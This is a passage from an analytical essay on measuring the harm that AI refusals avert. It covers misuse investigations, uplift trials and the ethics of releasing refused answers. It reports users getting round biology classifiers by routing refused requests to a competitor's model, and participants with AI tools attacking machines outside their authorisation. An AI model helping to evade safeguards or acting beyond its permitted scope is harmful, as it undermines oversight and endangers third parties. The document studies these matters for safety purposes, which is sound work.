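### Following up only the most suspicious accounts

An investigation can reveal much more than a log of the messages a user sends after a refusal, but it is expensive, so developers investigate the accounts that worry them most.

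Suppose a developer refuses requests from 100,000 accounts in a month. Investigators look into the 100 most suspicious accounts and find that 30 belong to people working on something harmful. If the developer applied that 30% rate to every account, it would estimate that 30,000 belong to such people. If the other 99,900 accounts include only 200 more, the true total is 230, or 0.23%, and the estimate is about 130 times too high.

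In general,

rate among accounts followed up = true rate × (share of harmful accounts followed up / share of all accounts followed up)

In the example, investigators followed up 13% of the harmful accounts but only 0.1% of all accounts, which explains the factor of 130. The better they are at choosing whom to investigate, the more their results exaggerate the overall rate. The developer can't correct for this without knowing how many harmful accounts it missed. It knows for certain only that at least 30 of the 100,000 accounts were harmful. A random sample of the remaining accounts would give it a better estimate of how many it missed, if investigators examined those accounts as thoroughly.

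### Anthropic's biology investigations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, is the fullest public account of what refused users did next. One of its investigations began in May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could aid vaccine development but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work would take place at a military institute. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application. The company investigated anyway because the combination of subject and institution worried it.

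The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up so that a competitor's model received the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The virus research continued, and Claude gave editorial help with papers describing it.

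In this case, refusing the request didn't stop the project. A developer that looked only at the blocked conversation would have counted the refusal as a success. The refusal may still have slowed the work or made it worse, depending on how good the competitor's answers were, but Anthropic couldn't see those answers or what happened in the laboratory. Anthropic knew the research had continued only because it could see the scientists using Claude for other parts of it. If they had moved everything to the other model, they would have looked like users who had given up.

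Displacement can also happen within one company's products. In a second case, a researcher studying bird flu spent weeks working with Anthropic's weakest models because the company's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The refusals probably did reduce the help the researcher received.

Anthropic does sometimes learn what happened in the outside world, though few users report their results promptly. In a weapons case from the same report, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of a group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed.

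Intent was harder to establish than displacement. Anthropic writes of the scientists in its five biology cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The company couldn't determine their intent even with thousands of messages from some of them, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) also reports. The scientists may not have known what their work was for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A user's intent is a poor guide to the risk if someone else decides how to use the results.

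The five cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic chose them as notable and novel examples and says they aren't typical misuse. In three of them, Claude answered most of the requests because the classifier was meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these projects involved other kinds of research. Those three cases therefore reveal little about refused requests.

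Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This isn't a harm rate either, since the search covered answered requests as well as refused ones and dual-use research isn't necessarily harmful. But it is a reason to be careful about using suspicion as a proxy for harm, because most of the work was ordinary even though Anthropic had chosen whom to examine based on who they worked for.

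### Banned accounts and later violence

Sometimes an outcome comes to light by accident. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its abuse detection flagged it for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the police but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. British Columbia has since sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

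A ban amounts to refusing everything the account would have asked for afterwards. Harm followed this refusal, so Y(0) was 1 in the notation of the first section. Unless further conversations would have changed her mind, Y(1) was also 1. The case would then count towards harm if answered, even though the ban averted nothing. This is a simplification, because the ban may not have ended her use of ChatGPT. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that she opened a second account.

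The case proves that some banned users go on to commit serious violence. The minimum rate depends on how many people OpenAI had banned for similar reasons. One known attack means a rate of at least 1 in 10,000 if there were 10,000 of them, or at least 1 in a million if there were a million. The case sets no useful upper limit, because other banned users may have committed crimes that nobody connected with their accounts. A mass shooting leads people to search the attacker's online history, but an assault or a threat often won't.

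Looking backwards from attacks measures the share of attackers who had been banned, rather than the share of banned users who became attackers. Suppose investigators checked the AI accounts of all 20 people who carried out a mass attack in some year and found that companies had banned 10 of them beforehand. Half of the attackers would have been banned, but if the companies had banned a million people in total, only 1 in 100,000 banned users would have been an attacker. The second figure is the harm rate, though the first could help in deciding whether bans are worth reporting to the police.

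Reports to the police are another possible proxy, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also didn't break the figure down, so outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals involved refused requests or led to an arrest (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The count also depends on OpenAI's rules, since a lower threshold produces more referrals even if users are no more dangerous. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company said it had changed its rules in ways that would have brought the attacker's messages to police attention (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*,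 2026).

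## How much difference would the answer have made?

In an uplift trial, researchers ask volunteers to attempt a safe task that resembles part of a harmful one. They give an AI model to some randomly chosen volunteers, leave the rest with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody has to answer a real attacker's request.

A trial measures two success rates, p₁ for the group with AI and p₀ for the control group without it. In the chain from request to harm, p₁ estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds given an answer. A developer also needs p₀ to work out how much harm a refusal averted. A trial can't estimate how many people mean harm or how many of those would make an attempt, because the researchers ask every volunteer to try.

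A large uplift can therefore go with a much smaller rise in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed with a search engine, 9% with an older AI model, and 10% with the newest one. A trial comparing the newest model with a search engine would measure an uplift of five percentage points. But if refused users fall back to the older model, the refusal lowers their success rate by only one point. Most trials use a search engine, so they probably overstate what one developer's refusals achieve. They probably also overstate it because the volunteers with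 AI get help with harmless questions that a filter would have let through. A trial could avoid both problems by adding a group that uses the same model with its safeguards and fallback switched on.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but didn't tell them which methods or materials to use.

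The researchers randomly chose 77 of the 153 participants, who could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their computers. All of them had taken a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

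The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (p₁/p₀) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

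The range is this wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore can't show that AI makes no difference, since it would probably have missed a doubling.

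The intermediate results are more informative, and they mostly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the final step of assembling DNA. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for that task.

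Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in people's skill. For the core sequence, it gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. They chose this analysis after the planned one proved too weak, so it deserves less confidence than a prediction made in advance. It is still the better guide to p₁ because it uses hundreds of task results rather than nine completions.

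### From a ratio to extra successes

A risk ratio says little about harm until it is combined with a baseline. The number of extra successes per 100 attempts is

100 × p₀ × (risk ratio − 1)

With the control group's 6.6% as p₀, the pooled estimate becomes:

| Pooled estimate | Risk ratio | Successes per 100 attempts with AI | Change from 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.69 | 4.6 | 2 fewer |
| Central | 1.32 | 8.7 | 2 more |
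| High end | 2.35 | 15.5 | 9 more |

The baseline is uncertain too. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Over that range, the central ratio implies one to five extra successes per 100 attempts.

A real attack would almost certainly have a lower baseline than these exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of known plots by groups and individuals outside governments. In 89 biological plots, the planners apparently intended to release something harmful. They did so in 23, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties. If those plots are typical, the rule for zero events puts the success rate of mass-casualty attempts below about 3.4%, and it could be far lower.

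If the true baseline were 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 1.32 would add about three successes per 10,000 attempts. But the ratio might be different for a harder task, because AI could help most where people nearly always fail without it. If AI raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that would be a tenfold increase in a very serious harm, yet a trial with 153 volunteers would usually produce no successes in the control group and at most one in the AI group. Trials can measure uplift well only on tasks that a fair number of people complete, and those tasks are easier than the ones that worry developers most.

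### The same models at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% for novices with only the internet to a little over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. In three of the four sets of problems that had expert results, novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

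Differences between the tasks probably explain the gap between this result and the laboratory trial's. Newer models can't explain it, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. At a desk, a volunteer can copy the AI's answer, and the AI working alone often scored higher than the volunteers who used it. In a laboratory, the volunteer still has to keep cells alive and notice when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

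Novices may also have used the AI badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But the people who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped much.

Incentives also differed. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the people who did the written problems were staff on an hourly wage, with no reward for correct answers. They mention this as a reason not to cheat, but it also gave participants less reason to try hard. If people without AI gave up sooner on problems they found hopeless, the gap would be larger than among people determined to succeed. The laboratory volunteers were also paid hourly, but they received a bonus for completing the protocol.

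The desk study also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. Much of the measured uplift therefore came from requests that the models answered. That uplift shows how much AI can help with such problems, but it isn't an estimate of how much harm the refusals prevented.

An earlier laboratory pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was too small to show whether AI helped. The ten volunteers were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and they had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no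 difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports one more success in the control group but gives the total as three rather than two.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version used in the trial itself didn't seem to have this problem, but some volunteers said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should record where people fail and why, instead of aiming for statistical significance. This advice is sensible for improving safeguards, but a developer estimating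 p₁ still needs enough volunteers to count successes.

### Developers' own trials

Developers also run uplift trials, usually by having people write plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4 in 2024, so the institute may have counted only recent models.

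Gupta and colleagues, most of whom were at Amazon when they did the work, compare that trial with several others:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND (a research organisation), 2024 | 15 teams | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
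| Anthropic, laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 people | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | 8–10 per group | 1.70 times the control group's result |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8–10 per group | 2.53 times the control group's result |

The comparison is second-hand and lists the desk study under the wrong lead author, so anyone relying on a particular figure should check the original. Newer models appear to give more uplift, but the trials used different tasks and scoring, and most were too small to detect a moderate effect.

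A ratio of 2.53 in plan scores also doesn't mean that 2.53 times as many attacks would succeed. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, each worth ten points. If AI helps someone get six steps right instead of two, the score triples, but the plan still fails. Fixing the last wrong step, however, adds only ten points and makes the whole plan work.

In Amazon's own trial, 527 participants with limited technical education wrote attack plans for invented scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some had only public tools, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some used the model only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological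 plans met this standard.

The grades show how hard it is to estimate p₁ from a plan. For the biological plans that people wrote or revised with the model, technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while specialists in terrorism and security operations put it at 25%. Nobody can find out which estimate was closer without carrying out the plans. After the trial, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in new tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Testing a model before and after adding safeguards comes closer to measuring the effect of refusals than comparing the model with a search engine does.

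Comparing one AI model with another is useful for the same reason. Anthropic reports two biology uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. Falling back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 would have added about two critical errors on average, but it is hard to tell how much this would have changed the chance of success, because every protocol still had critical errors.

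### What a trial should report

Readers can judge these results only if the researchers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, such as which safeguards were active and how uncertain the scores are. It cites Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as an example of a test that may be of limited use if outsiders can't scrutinise its methods. The standard is mainly for automated benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

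*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) fills some of that gap with 33 guidelines. Several concern problems that a drug trial wouldn't have, such as people in the control group secretly using AI at home or a company updating the model halfway through. In the laboratory trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, although leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, and the AI group got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks.

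The guidelines also recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for claiming a new effect. Among people who attended nearly every laboratory session, the AI group did better at growing cells (p = 0.025), a result that meets the usual threshold but not the stricter one. A strict threshold makes sense for scientific claims, but it could be dangerous to make safety decisions as if every result that misses it showed no effect. For safety decisions, the full range of plausible effects is therefore more useful than whether the result is significant.

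### A trial on cyberattacks

Computer security is easier to study because the stand-in task can be nearly identical to the harmful one. In penetration testing, people attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a log records how far they got. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding tool running a DeepSeek model. Each participant then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network.

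Of the 20 people with AI, 13 (65%) found weaknesses on the internal machines, which were not directly reachable from outside, compared with 3 of the 20 without AI (15%). The difference is 50 percentage points, though with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be from about 20 to 70 points. Even a 20-point gap would be far larger than the central estimate of two extra successes per 100 in the laboratory.

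The result depended on both the person and the AI. When the researchers let the same AI work without a person for the same length of time, it found 22 weaknesses in the outer part of the network but never got inside. Several participants got further by telling it to drop an attack that had stalled and try another. A developer that tested only the AI would have concluded that it couldn't break into this network and underestimated p₁ for people using it. In the desk study, by contrast, the AI often did better alone, so tests without people can be wrong in either direction.

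The trial also found a risk from users who mean no harm. With AI, 15 of the 20 participants tested machines or networks that they had no permission to touch, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. On a real network, some of those actions could disrupt someone else's systems, which would be an accident in the sense used in the first section.

An estimate of harm averted can use the 50-point difference only as a rough upper limit, because the control group could use no AI at all, whereas an attacker whom one company refuses can try another company's model. Yu and colleagues chose their setup partly because its safety refusals rarely interrupted authorised security work. An attacker could choose it for the same reason, and a refusal elsewhere might then barely lower the attacker's success rate.

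Trials of this kind may also work for other harms. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that large randomised trials of political persuasion appeared in 2025. Persuasion is easier to measure than laboratory skill because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation.

### From volunteers to attackers, and from 2025 to 2026

Some differences between volunteers and attackers raise the estimate and others lower it. An attacker may have years instead of eight weeks, along with money, colleagues and a stronger motive. The laboratory volunteers could not ask anyone for help or study the subject outside their sessions. But they had a stocked laboratory and no reason to hide. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and let people do them separately. The trial provides no evidence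 about how much AI would help with the missing parts.

The volunteers were also novices, while Anthropic's reasons for the Fable 5 filter include concern about well-resourced groups. An expert starts with a higher p₀, which leaves less room for improvement, but can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Trials with expert teams would address this more directly, but they are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

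The age of the results matters even more, because AI companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. According to METR's account of a researcher who helped run the trial, companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The researcher proposes a new trial about every six months, to check whether the faster tests that companies run on each model still predict what people can do with it.

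The same researcher suspects that trials may underestimate real uplift, since users need time to learn what a model can do and other companies need time to build tools around it. Several people nonetheless lowered their estimates of the risk after the trial, because most experts and forecasters had expected a larger effect. That was reasonable for the models of mid-2025, but applying the same numbers to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake.

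In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", and that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In the Fable 5.1 system card the following month, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

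These judgments don't contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern models released about a year later and describe what a model could do for some users rather than how much it helps the average novice. For a current model, they are better evidence that uplift exists than a trial of its predecessors is. But "significant" could describe a rise in the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 5% to 30%. Answering would add nearly 300 times as many attacks in the second case as in the first.

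## May a developer answer a dangerous request to learn what follows?

Answering a random sample of refused requests is the most direct way to measure how often they would have caused harm, but it means that a company sometimes helps people it has reason to think are dangerous. Most people would accept this for a student's homework question that a filter had blocked out of caution, but not for a request about making a pandemic virus. Between these extremes, whether it is acceptable depends on who could get hurt, how badly, and whether anyone would notice.

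### People who never agreed to take part

US research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement by a national commission. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes it as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report has three principles. Respect for persons means that people should normally enter research voluntarily and with enough information. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing benefits. Justice concerns who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

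A developer could ask its users to agree to an experiment, but users aren't the only people at risk. In one case from Anthropic's September threat report, criminals using Claude broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Those customers had no say in how Claude responded to the attackers. If a developer answered randomly chosen requests that it would normally refuse, people like them would bear much of the risk, while the developer and its future users would get most of the benefit.

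Research ethicists call such people bystanders, and the rules protect them much less than they protect participants. Steel (2026) writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that US regulations set no specific limit on the risk a study may impose on bystanders and don't require their consent. But a panel that considered deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika wanted researchers to reduce the risk to bystanders to near zero, because bystanders generally can't know about such a risk, consent to it or protect themselves from it.

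Steel rejects the idea that every bystander should have a veto. Almost any trial affects outsiders, even if it only makes parking harder, so a universal veto would make research impossible. People also routinely impose small risks on others without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians.

Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that research subjects differ morally from bystanders because researchers use subjects, but not bystanders, as a means to their results. People harmed by random release don't fit neatly into either group. If a Zika trial infects a neighbour, the infection is an accident that adds nothing to the study, whereas a fraud that results from a released answer is part of the data the developer is collecting. The developer would be just as happy to record no frauds, so it doesn't need a victim in the way that a drug trial needs patients. But it would count any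 victim's loss in its estimate, which makes it hard to excuse the missing consent by calling the victim a bystander.

The comparison with driving also works only for small, familiar risks. The Center for Health Security (2023) points out that research on enhanced pandemic pathogens could harm anyone in the United States, and that the public hasn't consented to this risk and most people haven't heard of it. People in other countries could be harmed too, because pathogens cross borders. Releasing answers about such pathogens would create a similar risk with fewer controls, since the developer may not know who the user is or where they work.

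### When is uncertainty a good enough reason?

Doctors often justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning that the profession as a whole is uncertain which treatment is better. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials*, a survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan, applied this test to a trial of talking therapy for young people who had harmed themselves. Individual clinicians could prefer one treatment, as long as the group as a whole was uncertain.

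A developer may be very uncertain about the harm rate without being in equipoise. Suppose experts estimate that between one in a billion and one in a million answers to a certain kind of weapons request would lead to an attack, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people. Even at the low end, every 100,000 answers would cause one death on average, so the experts might all agree that refusing is better. They could reasonably disagree, however, about whether refusing does any good when a filter blocks biology coursework out of caution.

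Ethics reviewers also separate the risk that people already face from the risk that a study adds. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a trial in which some reviewers worried about randomly assigning people at risk of suicide to ordinary care. The researchers explained that those patients would get the same treatment they would have had without the study.

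If a system already refuses a type of request, answering a random sample of those requests adds whatever harm the answers cause. A developer that is about to tighten its filter can avoid this added harm by first applying the new rules to a random half of accounts and comparing the two groups. Nobody gets a dangerous answer that the old rules would have refused, and the comparison can estimate how much harm refusing prevents, if the developer can observe the harm. This works only for requests that the system currently answers, so it can't measure the harm rate among those it has always refused.

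### Knowingly helping

According to Just Security, aiding and abetting in US criminal law typically requires acting with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and knowing about the crime isn't enough. A developer running a random release wants to count crimes and would prefer to find none, so it would probably lack that purpose. Avoiding the details wouldn't protect it, however, because prosecutors can sometimes use deliberate ignorance as evidence of a guilty state of mind.

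In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court described aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. It ruled for social media companies whose platforms Islamic State had used. A random release looks worse than ordinary operation under this test, because the company has chosen to answer a request that its system had already identified as dangerous.

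US federal law is stricter about weapons. It is a crime to give someone information about making an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use the information for a violent federal crime. A developer that knows only that one request in 100,000 is malicious doesn't know that any particular user has this intent. If a message announces the plan, the developer may well know, so it should never answer such a request.

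Some officials want to hold AI companies responsible even for answers that nobody chose to release. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave before a university shooting in which two people died (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). The company denies responsibility. The state sued in June, and WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reports on a further filing in September. The attorney general has also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026).

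Victims' families once sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual, for aiding and abetting murder, and the publisher settled for undisclosed millions, according to Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill*. A developer that released dangerous answers on purpose would be easier to sue than one whose filter had failed, because its research plan would state how much harm it expected.

Therapists may have to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, a duty that all but four US states recognise in some form. An article in Lawfare discusses extending it to AI companies. A developer with such a duty couldn't simply watch what a threatening user did next.

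### The case for measuring

The best argument for random release is that refusing is also an untested policy that people never agreed to. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, it didn't ask biologists for consent or measure how much harm the block would prevent. Refusals can hurt people, as they hurt rejected loan applicants in South Africa, and a developer that never answers any of these requests may not discover that harm. The Belmont Report says that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful". It also says that respecting people means not obstructing their choices unless they are clearly detrimental to others, and most refused requests may not meet that standard.

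People seem to judge experiments more harshly than untested policies. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some participants read that the director prints the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director puts them on posters, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74.

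In the four experiments where the researchers analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked the people affected for consent or informed them. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, though nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

Another of the studies covered seven other subjects:

| Subject | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Object to testing A against B |
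|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think these results have a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to being served a dessert that contains one or the other at random, even if they have nothing against experiments. The table fits this explanation well. In six of the seven rows, the share of people who object to the test is smaller than the shares who object to each policy added together. In the remaining row, poverty relief, it is only 0.3 percentage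 points larger.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by showing all three options to each of 1,955 people. They found that 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert explanation can't account for. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

The aversion also depends on how researchers ask. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, a later team found the aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in their other studies. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked people in Germany about a scheme that helps poorer households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% judged a randomised experiment the morally best option. But when another 500 people made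 a choice that could determine how the scheme treated 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 officials and practitioners. Participants could earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data. Even so, moral disapproval in a survey doesn't mean that people would reject an experiment in practice.

This evidence supports random release only where answering everyone and refusing everyone would both be acceptable. Refusing all coursework questions about cells is acceptable, if annoying, and so is answering them all, so it would be odd to object to a random mixture. Answering every request for help with a pandemic virus is unacceptable, and an experiment that answers 1% of them is objectionable for the same reason, even though it affects fewer people. Dietvorst and colleagues advise organisations to make experiments acceptable by leaving out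 objectionable policies, which here would mean not answering the requests.

### Could the developer accept three harms?

The 3/n rule for harmless releases suggests a simple test for the cases in between. A developer needs about 3/q of them to rule out a harm rate of q. If the true rate is in fact q, that many releases would lead to

(3/q) × q = 3 harms

on average. The answer is three whether q is one in a hundred or one in a million. If the developer learns of only a share s of the harms, it needs 3/(qs) releases, and these would lead to 3/s harms. Before starting, it should therefore ask whether it could defend causing 3/s harms of the kind it is studying. The true number might be much lower, but a developer that already knew this wouldn't need the experiment.

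This leads to a rule that a developer could apply in order:

1. If one harm could be catastrophic, or could kill or permanently injure someone who never used the system, don't release.
2. If the person asking could come to serious harm, compare only responses that experts would accept giving to everyone.
3. If the developer would learn of few of the harms, don't release, because 3/s is large and a finding of no harm would mean little.
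4. Otherwise, if experts really are uncertain whether answering is better, release a small random share after an outside review.

Here is how the rule applies to three refused requests:

| | Harsh joke | Overdose threshold of a medicine | Dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Hurt feelings | A death | Thousands of deaths |
| Can anyone repair it? | Usually | No | No |
| Would the developer see it? | Mostly, in the text | Rarely | Almost never |
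| Who bears the risk? | The target of the joke | Usually the user or someone close to them | Strangers, perhaps worldwide |
| Random release? | Yes | Only between two safe responses | No |

Suppose someone wants a cruel joke for a colleague's leaving party. The harm from three bad jokes is small compared with the value of learning whether a filter is too strict. Online platforms routinely compare versions of their messages without asking users, and *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the risk of such tests as usually minimal, though it advises more care with sensitive topics. The developer should still exclude requests that look like part of a harassment campaign, since the target's distress could be serious and wouldn't be visible in the text.

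The overdose question is harder because either answering or refusing could lead to a death. The user might be a nurse, a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets, or someone thinking of suicide. Experts could be uncertain about the best response, but the developer would rarely find out what happened, so it shouldn't randomly choose between giving only a number and refusing. It could compare two careful responses that both tell the user how to reach emergency help, one of which also asks what happened before saying anything else. As in the suicide-prevention trial, people might already be at high risk, but the study would add little to that risk. The developer could measure how many users followed the link to a poisons helpline, though this wouldn't show how many survived.

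The pathogen request fails at the first step. Lowering the probability of answering it to one in a million doesn't change this, because the experiment would still be informative only if something terrible happened. Advocates of answering could reply that blocking virology also delays vaccines, which causes deaths. That is a serious harm, but the developer can measure it by giving access to known scientists instead of answering anonymous requests at random.

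### Learning without releasing

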